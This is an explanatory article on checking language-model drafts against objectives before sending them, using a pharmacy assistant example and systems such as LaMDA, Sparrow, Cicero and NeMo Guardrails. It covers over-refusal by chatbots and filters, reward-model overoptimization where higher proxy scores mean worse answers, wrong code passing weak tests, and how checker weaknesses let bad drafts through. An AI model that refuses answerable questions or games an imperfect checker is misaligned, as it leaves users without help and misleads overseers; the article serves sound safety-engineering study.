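# Checking a language model's draft answers against stated objectives before they are sent

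## What it means to check an answer before sending it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one, usually with some randomness. The same question can therefore produce different answers. The simplest chatbot sends the first answer it generates. A developer can instead have the system treat each answer as a draft, test it against stated objectives, and send it only if it passes.

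A chatbot can give very different answers to the same question. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, asked six freely available chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. Each of the six investigators also gave one chatbot the same prompts three times, in a new browser session each time. The spread in daily dose, measured as a percentage of the lowest dose given, ranged from zero to 1,000 per cent. The average spread was lowest for OpenEvidence, a product trained on medical literature, at 50 per cent, and highest for ChatGPT, at 469 per cent. These were hard cases, on which experts often give a range, and the tests date from July to September 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to everyday questions today.

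Answers to ordinary patient questions show a milder form of this variation. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice for patients*, researchers asked three public chatbots questions about diabetes medicines during the fast, then repeated the questions two weeks later. The two accuracy ratings matched exactly in 67.4 per cent of cases, and the two safety ratings in 83.3 per cent. In about a third of cases, one answer was therefore rated more accurate than the other, though updates to the chatbots may explain some of the differences. A filter that chooses among drafts needs this variation, because generating more drafts doesn't help if they all contain the same mistake.

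### A pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy puts an assistant on its website and sets it three objectives: answer the customer's question, use only information from the product leaflet packed with the medicine, and give no personal dosing advice. A customer asks whether a certain painkiller is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. The leaflet contains a warning about taking the two together and advice to speak to a pharmacist first.

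One draft passes on the warning and the advice. Another assures the customer that two tablets a day will be fine, which is personal dosing advice. A third recommends a herbal alternative that is not in the leaflet. A fourth contains only an apology and a refusal to discuss medicines. Only the first should be sent. The fourth breaks no rule about leaflets or doses, but it fails because the customer asked something that the leaflet covers.

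### The five parts of a filter

Every filter of this kind has five parts, and whoever builds it has to make a decision about each.

An objective is a stated goal or constraint that a draft has to meet. The pharmacy has three objectives, and they conflict. The more cautious the assistant is about anything involving doses, the more customers leave without an answer.

The generator is the model that writes the drafts. Its instructions and sampling settings determine how much one draft differs from the next.

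The checker is whatever judges a draft. It can be an ordinary program, such as one that searches for a number followed by "mg". It can be a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories such as "personal dosing advice" and "everything else". The generator can also check its own draft when prompted again to judge whether the draft breaks a rule.

Another common checker is a reward model, a model trained to predict how good people (or another judge) would find an answer. To build one, developers typically show people several answers to the same question, record which one they prefer, and train the model to give that answer a higher score than the others. Because the score predicts opinions, a fluent draft with a wrong dose may score well if the people who supplied the preferences could not tell it was wrong.

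The acceptance rule turns the checker's output into a decision about what to send. In rejection sampling, the system generates drafts until one passes, usually up to a maximum number of attempts. In best-of-N, it generates N drafts and sends the one with the highest score, even if that score is low.

The last part is handling a rejected draft. The system can generate another, revise the draft, replace it with prepared text, or refuse to answer. Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook tried two kinds of replacement in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020). One was a fixed apology that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." The other changed the subject to a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that the public chatbot BlenderBot 3 also gave a canned reply when its safety classifier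 flagged a draft as unsafe. Changing the subject would make no sense in a pharmacy, where the obvious replacement is an offer to put the customer through to a pharmacist.

### Checking the request, the draft and the record

Xu and colleagues applied their classifier to both the user's message and the bot's reply, and the two checks catch different things. A check on the request might block "How many of these can I take?" because it looks like a request for personal dosing advice, even though a good draft could give the standard dose printed in the leaflet and suggest asking the pharmacist about anything particular to the customer. Conversely, a harmless question about how to store the tablets can produce a draft that discusses doses, which a check on the request can't catch.

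Monitoring starts after the answer has been sent. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes it separately from the classifiers that run during a conversation with Claude, the company's chatbot. Those classifiers can trigger extra instructions that steer a response or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Monitoring covers traffic across many conversations, partly to find misuse that shows up only in aggregate. It can lead to a closed account or a better checker later, but it can't prevent a customer from reading a wrong dose in an answer that has already been sent.

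*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers other things that can be checked, including the model's internal computations and the reasoning text that some models write before the answer. The draft has the advantage of being the exact text that the user would receive.

Checking a draft does not by itself train the model. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies written feedback by when it takes effect. Criticism applied while the model is answering changes that one answer, while the same criticism used in training changes the model's parameters and therefore every later answer. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own drafts against written principles, and developers then train it on the results.

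Developers now tend to combine these measures so that one can stop what another misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls filters on inputs and outputs very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. It also says there is limited evidence on how safeguards perform across real-world uses. The pharmacy therefore can't learn much about its own filters from a general endorsement, and will have to count their errors itself.

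### Two kinds of error

Xu and colleagues identify two ways a checker can go wrong. It can flag safe replies, which spoils the conversation, or miss unsafe ones, which then reach the user. The table shows the four possible outcomes, using invented numbers for 1,000 pharmacy drafts, 100 of which break an objective.

| | Checker passes the draft | Checker flags the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is acceptable | Good answer goes out (855) | False positive: good answer lost or delayed (45) |
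| Draft breaks an objective | Missed violation: bad answer goes out (10) | Caught violation (90) |

Recall is the share of violating drafts that the checker catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable drafts that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent. Despite the high recall and low false-positive rate, a third of the 135 flagged drafts were acceptable.

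As violations become rarer, a larger share of the flagged drafts are good ones. If only 10 drafts in 1,000 break an objective, the same checker catches 9 of them and wrongly flags about 50 good ones. It now stops more than five good drafts for every bad one, even though its recall and false-positive rate are unchanged.

Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that should have been answered. It is measured over requests, while the false-positive rate is measured over drafts, so the two can differ. If the system refuses as soon as a draft fails the check, every false positive becomes an over-refusal. If it generates another draft instead and that one passes, the customer still gets an answer a few seconds later.

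The generator can also over-refuse before any checker is involved. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, researchers asked two chatbots the same patient questions three times each, and Google's Gemini occasionally refused once, twice or all three times. A filter that tested only for harm would have passed every refusal. If the filter's objectives had included answering the question, it could have discarded the refusal and sent another draft in the cases where Gemini refused only once or twice.

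### LaMDA and Sparrow

The idea is older than today's chatbots. In 2020, Xu and colleagues already called a separate safety classifier a classic approach. Two systems from 2022 described the whole procedure in detail, and they combined safety and quality in opposite ways.

The first was Google's LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) wrote a list of safety objectives and had crowdworkers label about 48,000 turns of conversation against it. They used the labels to train LaMDA to rate its own drafts, so the same model wrote and checked each answer. Checking took little extra compute because the model had already processed the conversation and the draft and needed only a few more tokens to produce a rating.

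The system first dropped every draft whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by quality, using three predicted probabilities:

quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The last two terms discourage bland answers. Thoppilan and colleagues cite GenericBot, a trivial program that replies "I don't know" to every question and "Ok" to every statement. It scores 70 per cent on sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models. Under LaMDA's formula, a bland draft with probabilities of 0.95, 0.1 and 0.05 scores 3.0, while a more specific draft with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 3.8.

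LaMDA was significantly safer than the same model before this work, though its answers were still much less safe than the crowdworkers' own. Thoppilan and colleagues also used the new ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, and trained the generator on them. The safety gain they report is for the filter and this training combined, so it can't be attributed to the filter alone.

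DeepMind's Sparrow followed in September 2022. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke good behaviour down into 23 short rules and asked people to try to make the model break them one at a time. They used the results to train a rule model, which takes a conversation and one rule and estimates the probability that the assistant followed that rule. A second reward model predicted which answers people would prefer.

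For each reply Sparrow drew eight drafts, four written without looking anything up and four based on web search results, and sent the one with the highest combined score:

score = [e^P ÷ (e^P + e^A)] × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the draft's preference score and A is the average preference score, so the first factor is one half for a draft of average appeal and approaches 1 for a very appealing one. Each R is the estimated probability that the draft follows one of the n rules, and the second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

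That mean penalises a single likely violation only lightly. Suppose a draft is certain to follow 22 rules but has only a 10 per cent chance of following the 23rd. Its second factor is 0.1 to the power 1/23, or about 0.90, so the likely violation lowers its score by only about a tenth. If its first factor is 0.6, it beats a draft that follows every rule and has a first factor of 0.5. In LaMDA's scheme, high quality cannot make up for a failed safety check, but the threshold may leave no draft to send, whereas Sparrow always selects one.

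When people deliberately tried to make Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. This figure, too, reflects both reranking and training, since Glaese and colleagues had also trained the generator against both reward models. They found that reranking consistently made people prefer the answers more often, whichever version of the generator they used. Combining reranking with training gave the best results on both preference and rule-following. They also noted a basic conflict between harmlessness and usefulness, since an assistant that always replies "I can't answer that" is perfectly harmless but not very useful.

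Sparrow's results are less encouraging for the pharmacy than the average, because the medical rule was one of five on which Sparrow's methods brought no improvement. That rule is close to the pharmacy's own. It forbids medical advice, directs people to a doctor, and allows general questions about biology and medicine. LaMDA's objectives were stricter, ruling out advice about medical issues and drugs, which would cover much of what a pharmacy assistant is for. Glaese and colleagues suspected that web searches often turned up convincing support for medical answers, and that they had collected too little data on these five rules. They also pointed out that many of the people choosing preferred answers had never worked on the rule-breaking task, so these people may have rewarded violations without knowing it.

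Neither system shows when checking drafts improves the answers people receive, or how many good answers such a filter blocks. A pharmacy would need to know both before relying on one.

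## Turning a stated objective into a test

A new member of staff would understand the instruction "Give no personal dosing advice", but a filter needs a test that each draft either passes or fails. The sentence "the usual dose is one tablet every six hours" could be a line from the medicine's leaflet or advice to a particular customer, and someone has to decide which of these the objective rules out. The builder can then write the test as a program, a principle for a model to apply, or a score learned from examples.

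### Three forms of test

A program suits any objective that someone can define exactly. It can check that an answer has fewer than 100 words, that it contains no web address, or that generated code passes a set of tests. A proof checker, the strictest example, accepts a mathematical proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. Programs usually take little compute and give the same result every time, but they miss whatever the definition left out. Code can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried, and a valid proof may prove a slightly different theorem from the one its author wanted. In the pharmacy, a search for a number followed by "mg" would flag a dose copied from the leaflet but pass "two tablets a day will be fine".

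A model that applies a written principle can catch that second sentence, because it can judge what the words mean. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) covers a model built to classify text according to whatever policy the developer puts in its prompt. The guide recommends fixed rules for clear-cut matters such as keywords, and the model for satire, coded language and borderline cases. The developer can change the policy by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. The drawbacks are cost, delay and a verdict that depends on how the model interprets the wording.

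A learned score comes from a model, such as a reward model or a classifier, that has been trained on examples. It can capture qualities that people recognise but struggle to define, such as a considerate tone. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies a written policy.

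The score doesn't capture the reason behind the labels. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies ask what this means, and the person comparing them prefers the longer one. A model trained on that choice might learn to reward detail, but the person's written explanation was that the shorter reply seemed dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Bell and colleagues also point out that comparisons drawn from ordinary conversations underrepresent rare but serious harms. For example, a pharmacy could collect thousands of ratings of answers about side effects and storage, but hardly any about overdoses.

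### A real checker prompt

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks around a language model. The *LLM Self-Check* page of its documentation gives two example prompts for checking a draft. The shorter one consists of the draft and one question: "Is this output illegal, unethical, or harmful to any person?" If the checker answers yes, the system blocks the draft and sends "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" instead.

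The longer prompt includes the user's message as well as the draft, and lists six conditions. The draft should be "helpful, polite, and non-controversial" and should answer the user. It should contain no explicit content, no abusive or offensive language, no "harmful, sensitive, or personal information" and nothing racially insensitive. The checker must treat all six as strict rules and block a draft that breaks any. NVIDIA describes the short prompt as faster and the long one as more robust, and advises developers to use both only as starting points.

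Neither prompt would work for the pharmacy as written. The draft that only apologises should pass the short prompt, since an apology harms nobody, but fail the long one for not answering. The draft recommending a herbal remedy could pass both, because neither prompt mentions the leaflet.

The short prompt also leaves out the customer's question, and whether a draft is acceptable can depend on it. "Yes, that's fine" is harmless if the customer asked about storing tablets in a cupboard, but possibly dangerous if they asked about doubling the dose. A checker given only the answer can't distinguish these cases or judge whether the draft answers the question. It also needs the leaflet to test the leaflet objective.

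Some objectives can be checked from the draft alone. In another version of the page, NVIDIA gives the checker the user's message when testing for inappropriate content, but only the draft when testing for leaked data. An API key (a password for software) in the draft is a leak whatever the user asked. Leaving out the user's message also keeps out any instructions the user planted in it to make the checker approve the draft.

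### One verdict or one per principle

The long prompt produces a single yes or no for six conditions, so a developer reading the log can't see which condition a blocked draft failed. NeMo Guardrails also allows separate checks, each with its own prompt and optionally its own model. The checks run in order and stop at the first block, which saves computation but means the log shows only the first failure.

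Separate judgements also guard against the halo effect, in which a good or bad impression on one point affects the scores on others. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one criterion at a time in its main tests. The size of the effect in model judges is unsettled. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined 12 model judges scoring essays and found no credible evidence that they showed a stronger halo effect than trained people using the same scoring scheme, though the result depended on the calibration method. Splitting an objective into parts works best if each part tests one thing and doesn't depend on the others. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark for language models, designs its marking criteria this way.

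OpenAI found that each policy added to a prompt lowered accuracy slightly but meaningfully. In its evaluation, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time when it had to judge a text correctly under every policy supplied. A single mistake counts as a failure, so accuracy on each policy can be much higher. For example, with ten policies and independent errors, a checker that was right about 93 per cent of the time on each would get a similar score.

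### The worst score or the average

A checker that scores each objective separately needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose the pharmacy's checker scores each draft from 0 to 1 on each objective, and a draft needs 0.7 to pass.

| Draft | Answers the question | Uses only the leaflet | No personal dosing advice | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the warning and suggests speaking to a pharmacist | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
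| Passes on the warning, then tells the customer to take the leaflet's standard dose | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Apologises and refuses | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

All three drafts pass if their scores are averaged, although the second gives personal dosing advice and the third is useless. Only the first passes if each draft is judged by its worst score. A single low score lowers the average less when the list of principles is longer, as with Sparrow's 23 rules.

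The worst-score rule has the opposite weakness, because one mistaken low score rejects a good draft. If the checker wrongly fails a good draft on each principle 5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it rejects 14 per cent of good drafts with three principles and 69 per cent with 23. Real errors tend to overlap, which lowers these figures, but a long list of strict rules still needs a very accurate checker.

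The choice also depends on which objectives are hard limits and which can be traded off. An answer that gives a dangerous dose is unacceptable however clear it is, but a slightly abrupt answer may be worth sending if it is correct. The pharmacy could apply the worst-score rule to dosing advice and the leaflet, then rank the drafts that pass by how well they answer the question, much as LaMDA applied its safety threshold before ranking by quality. It would also need a minimum score for answering the question, or the apology would be sent if it were the only draft to pass.

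NVIDIA's long prompt treats politeness as strictly as explicit content, so a curt but accurate warning about a drug interaction could fail the check. OpenAI recommends stating which policy takes priority when policies conflict and sending ambiguous cases to a person, who here would be the pharmacist.

### How wording changes the verdict

"Sensitive" and "non-controversial" are risky words in a strict rule. A leaflet warning about pregnancy or erectile dysfunction is sensitive by most definitions, and an accurate answer about vaccines is controversial to some people. A checker that applied NVIDIA's conditions literally would block both. For data leaks, NVIDIA offers a more precise prompt that names database schemas, API keys, internal URLs and employee information. Another of its example data-leak prompts refers only to "sensitive or internal data", which could cover almost any information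 a company holds.

Even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, and end up with gaps or with filters that block too much. This is partly why OpenAI published ready-made policies on risks to teenagers. Its guide recommends defining key terms, giving short examples on both sides of the boundary, and avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually". The pharmacy's rule might be to flag any draft that recommends an amount or frequency for the individual customer, and to pass any draft that gives the standard dose and attributes it to the leaflet, with one example of each.

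*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested a model's moderation of images and text with no policy and then with one written by people. The paper measured the results by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are violations. F1 was higher with the human-written policy in all eight comparisons. The smallest gain was from 0.714 to 0.740 and the largest from 0.509 to 0.877. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed criteria also tended to make a judge's scores more consistent when the prompt changed.

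Adding more detail to a policy eventually stops helping. In early tests, gpt-oss-safeguard worked best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it gave reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens.

Rewording an objective can change a verdict even if the meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave model judges records of what AI agents had done and a policy for deciding whether the behaviour was safe. They then rewrote the policy, and three people confirmed that each rewrite meant the same as the original. A judge can give different verdicts on identical prompts, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which this happens.

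Equivalent rewrites changed 1.1 to 7.6 per cent of verdicts above the background rate among four small, cheap judges, though the lowest figure was not statistically significant. For most of the judges, the most disruptive edit was moving exceptions out of the clauses they qualified and into a section at the front. This alone changed 9.1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. Adding irrelevant version numbers and review notes changed 2.5 to 10.5 per cent of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

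Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning caused no extra verdict changes in the larger GPT-5.6-sol, so a stronger checker may largely remove this sensitivity to wording. Its verdicts still differed in 6.3 per cent of comparisons between runs of an identical prompt. A pharmacy using a cheap checker would need to retest it on a fixed set of labelled drafts after any edit to the prompt, even a cosmetic one.

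The judges did respond to real changes in the rules. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, the four small judges changed 32 to 71 per cent of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the marking criterion for health conversations while keeping each conversation and answer the same. The judge's verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8 per cent of cases for answers from the model Gemma and 32.2 per cent for answers from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the judge may also have been rating the answer's general quality and largely ignoring the criterion. A builder can test for this by reversing a few criteria and checking whether the verdicts change.

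### Cicero's message filters

An objective doesn't have to concern harm. Meta's Cicero, for example, played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make promises that don't bind them, and then move at the same time. Cicero negotiated in writing. In 40 online games against people, its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

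Before each message, a planning system chose moves for Cicero and suggested moves for the recipient. A language model wrote drafts to fit that plan, and several filters checked them.

One group of filters was designed to detect nonsense. The team trained 16 classifiers to tell real players' messages from corrupted ones. They corrupted messages by swapping place names, removing earlier parts of the conversation, or having a model fill in missing words without access to the board. Each classifier had its own threshold, and the team applied the worst-score rule by rejecting a draft if any classifier flagged it.

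Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) report in their supplement that the group of classifiers caught 90.2 per cent of the nonsense in the 1,448 messages used to set the thresholds, and flagged 63 per cent of all the messages. At that rate, Cicero would have needed an average of 2.72 drafts to get one through. The same figures imply that the classifiers rejected about 55 per cent of the sensible messages. On a separate set of 362 messages, they caught 83 per cent of the nonsense. In live games they rejected 53 per cent of drafts, although no single classifier rejected more than 20 per cent.

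A filter this strict might favour bland messages such as "ok", which rarely contain mistakes. According to the supplement, the effect was small. Median message length fell by 7.3 per cent overall and by 1.7 per cent among messages of at least 30 characters.

Another filter checked whether a draft matched Cicero's own plan. A model estimated how likely Cicero was to make its intended move given the conversation so far, then estimated it again with the draft added. The filter rejected the draft if adding it lowered the estimate enough. In a test on 1,013 messages, 20 of which contradicted the plan, the filter caught 65 per cent of the contradictions and rejected 24 per cent of the other messages, or about 18 consistent messages for each contradiction caught. A Diplomacy expert reviewed the filter's choices and agreed that most of the rejected messages were not clear contradictions, but judged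 that the remaining dialogue was better.

The value filter estimated whether a message would damage Cicero's prospects. A truthful, polite draft might tell an opponent exactly where Cicero was about to attack. The filter worked in four steps:

1. The language model wrote eight drafts.
2. For each draft, the system predicted how the recipient would play after reading it.
3. It calculated Cicero's expected final score if Cicero made its planned move against that play.
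4. If the drafts differed enough, it discarded the three with the lowest expected scores and picked one of the other five at random.

The filter acted only when the best and worst drafts differed by at least 0.007, on a scale where the average player scores 0.143, or by a ratio of at least 1.1. The team chose these limits so that it would act about 15 per cent of the time. They discarded the worst drafts instead of always sending the best, to prevent major blunders without restricting the dialogue too much. When experts compared accepted and rejected messages and had a preference, they chose the accepted one 62 per cent of the time and the rejected one 38 per cent.

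This filter served Cicero's interests, which often conflicted with the recipient's. That is acceptable in a board game, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use similar control over dialogue to defraud people, and nothing in the calculation prevents that.

Simple programs handled the rest. They blocked exact repeats, runs of very short messages, and about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", that tended to introduce invented facts about the outside world. Ready-made classifiers for abusive language were unsuitable because "Let's attack France" is a normal message in Diplomacy. The team extended a list of offensive words, partly by prompting the model with openings such as "He's such a..." and collecting the insults it produced. In a sample of 1,330 drafts, 84.5 per cent passed all these checks.

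Some errors still got through the filters. In one test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. Cicero's results against people don't show how much the filters contributed, because the team reported scores with and without them only for simulated games. Against six agents trained to imitate human players, Cicero scored 32.0 per cent with the nonsense filters and 35.8 per cent without them. Removing the filters let it send more messages, and the imitation agents responded to how many friendly messages they received but not visibly to the content.

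## Drawing several drafts and choosing among them

A checker that judges one draft at a time doesn't determine how many drafts to generate or which one to send. Rejection sampling sends the first draft that passes, but it works poorly when most of the generator's drafts don't meet the objectives. Best-of-N sends the highest-scoring of N drafts and works poorly when N is too large.

### Redrawing until a draft passes

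Suppose that a share v of the generator's drafts violate an objective. The checker has recall r, so it misses a share 1 − r of the violations. Its false-positive rate is f, so it passes a share 1 − f of the acceptable drafts. A draft can therefore get through in two ways. With probability v(1 − r), it violates the objective and the checker misses it. With probability (1 − v)(1 − f), it is acceptable and the checker passes it. The share of sent answers that violate the objective is then

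v(1 − r) ÷ [v(1 − r) + (1 − v)(1 − f)]

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, so if the drafts are independent, one that passes on the seventh attempt is exactly as likely to be bad as one that passes on the first. Redrawing gives more customers an answer, and the expected share of bad answers among those sent stays the same.

If a checker has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and 5 per cent of drafts violate the objective, the probability that a draft is bad and passes is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010. The probability that a draft is good and passes is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If the system keeps drafting until a draft passes, the checker cuts the share of bad answers sent from 5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and each answer takes only 1.1 drafts on average.

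Now suppose that 90 per cent of drafts violate the objective, perhaps because a customer insists on being told how many tablets to take. The probability that a draft is bad and passes the check becomes 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the probability that it is good and passes becomes 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. If the system redraws until a draft passes, about 65 per cent of the answers it sends are bad. If it stops after one draft, 18 per cent of requests get a bad answer and most get no answer.

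| Maximum number of drafts | Good answer sent | Bad answer sent | Nothing sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 18.0% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 47.4% | 27.6% |
| 8 | 31.9% | 60.5% | 7.6% |
| No limit | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0% |

Redrawing is therefore dangerous where the generator mostly fails. This checker divides the odds of a violation by 4.75, whatever the starting odds. Odds of 1 to 19 become about 1 to 90, but odds of 9 to 1 only fall to almost 2 to 1. In the second case, the checker would need a recall of about 99.9 per cent to reduce bad answers to 1 per cent of those sent.

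An average violation rate can hide this danger. Suppose one request in 20 is hard, and the generator fails 90 per cent of the time on hard requests but only 0.5 per cent of the time on the rest. About 5 per cent of all drafts are then bad. Putting that average into the formula gives a violation rate of 1.1 per cent among sent answers. With unlimited redrawing, the true rate is 3.4 per cent, and almost all of the violations come from the hard requests.

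Repeated rejections suggest that a request is hard. In this example, after two rejected drafts in a row, the request has a 91 per cent chance of being one of the hard ones. Stopping after two rejections leaves about 3 per cent of requests unanswered, and about 1.7 per cent get a bad answer. A low cap on attempts therefore improves safety as well as saving computation.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a limit on how much a checker's misses can lower the success rate in a more general setting, where both the generator's failure rate and the checker's errors can vary from task to task. With N drafts, the success rate is at most N times the checker's average miss rate below what the same checker would achieve if it never passed a wrong draft. If the checker misses one wrong draft in 1,000, the loss with ten drafts is at most one percentage point. If it misses one in five, the limit reaches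 100 percentage points at five drafts and guarantees nothing. Running the same checker again is not an easy fix, because its verdicts on one draft are not independent, and it will often pass a wrong draft that it passed the first time.

### Wrong answers that pass the tests

Code provides good evidence on redrawing because researchers can give the checker a limited set of tests, then use a thorough set to find what it missed. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) did this with short programming exercises in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted programs that passed an exercise's original tests, then ran those programs through a much larger hidden set. Papers on code call a wrong program that passes the first tests a "false positive", but the equivalent error in a safety filter is a missed violation.

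Weaker models produced more of these wrong programs. Even with unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the share of its accepted programs that are actually correct. For several models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 for each wrong program that passed. When there was a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free. This is because exercises that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard exercise is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero. The wrong programs that passed also complied less well with instructions about naming and comments,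 so users would have received code that was harder to read as well as faulty.

Much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, which suggests improving the checker before generating more drafts. The ceiling disappears if the checker never passes a wrong answer. A proof checker comes closest to this, and if it wrongly rejects a valid proof, the model only has to try again.

Later evidence from mathematics supports this. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic marking gave higher accuracy than marking by hand at every number of drafts tested, so drawing more drafts did not remove the bad solutions that automatic marking accepted. These solutions were more common on harder problems, and more common among general models than among models specialised in mathematics.

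The 2024 experiments used generators that are now old, including Llama 3.1 and Code Llama. Newer models need fewer attempts at exercises this short, so the optimal numbers of attempts are out of date. The ceiling still holds, because it follows mathematically from the checker being imperfect and applies to any generator that sometimes fails.

### Sending the highest-scoring draft

Best-of-N needs N independently written drafts and a checker that gives scores, such as a reward model. The system can only send something the generator might have written anyway, but selection changes how often each answer appears. Researchers measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible answer, they divide its probability under best-of-N by its probability under the generator alone and take the natural logarithm. They then average these logarithms over the answers sent. A divergence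 of zero means selection changed nothing. The unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.7.

For best-of-N, the divergence is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

This is about 0.64 nats at N = 4 and 1.84 nats at N = 16. A typical answer sent under best-of-4 is therefore about 1.9 times as likely as it would have been without selection, and one sent under best-of-16 is about 6.3 times as likely.

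The formula comes from ranking all possible drafts by score, with the worst at position 0 and the best at position 1. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere in this range. The best of N drafts lands at position u with probability density N × u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula.

The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers have treated it as exact. In their example, a model has two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. The good output can at most double in probability, however many drafts the system draws, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, where the generator hardly ever writes the same text twice,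 but it can be far too high for a yes-or-no question.

Beirami and colleagues also show that a draft chosen from N beats a fresh one, by the checker's scores, at most N/(N + 1) of the time. This limit is 80 per cent at N = 4, 94 per cent at N = 16 and 98 per cent at N = 64. Each step requires four times as many drafts, and the last raises the limit by only four percentage points.

The divergence is an average, so it is a poor guide to how much more likely a rare draft becomes. Best-of-N can make any single draft up to N times as likely. If the generator writes a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 drafts and the checker scores it above all other drafts, best-of-16 will send it about 16 times in 10,000.

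### Why a higher score can mean a worse answer

Suppose the pharmacy's reward model has one weakness. Of every 100 drafts, 59 are correct and score well, 40 are vague and score badly, and one is wrong but so confident and fluent that it gets the highest score. Best-of-N sends the wrong answer whenever it is among the drafts, and sends a vague one only if every draft is vague.

| N | Correct answer | Vague answer | Confident wrong answer |
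|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 40.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 52.6% | 0.0% | 47.4% |

The average proxy score rises with every row. True quality peaks at N = 5, and from N = 53 onward the pharmacy would do better to send the first draft unchecked. The first few drafts mostly help the system avoid vague answers, while later ones mostly give it more chances to pick an answer that benefits from the reward model's mistake.

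Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" score. They labelled pairs of answers with this model, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers by proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

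The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-N, it followed a simple curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score of an unfiltered draft is zero. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the checker's errors reduce quality. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results well in a new experiment that went up to N = 60,000.

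The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at N = 16, it would fall back to the level of an unfiltered draft at about N = 4,200. This decline is much slower than the one in the invented pharmacy example. A chatbot that draws four or eight drafts may therefore stay on the rising part of the curve if its reward model is reasonably good.

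Larger proxy models and more training data both improved the results. Proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection but did not over-optimise more.

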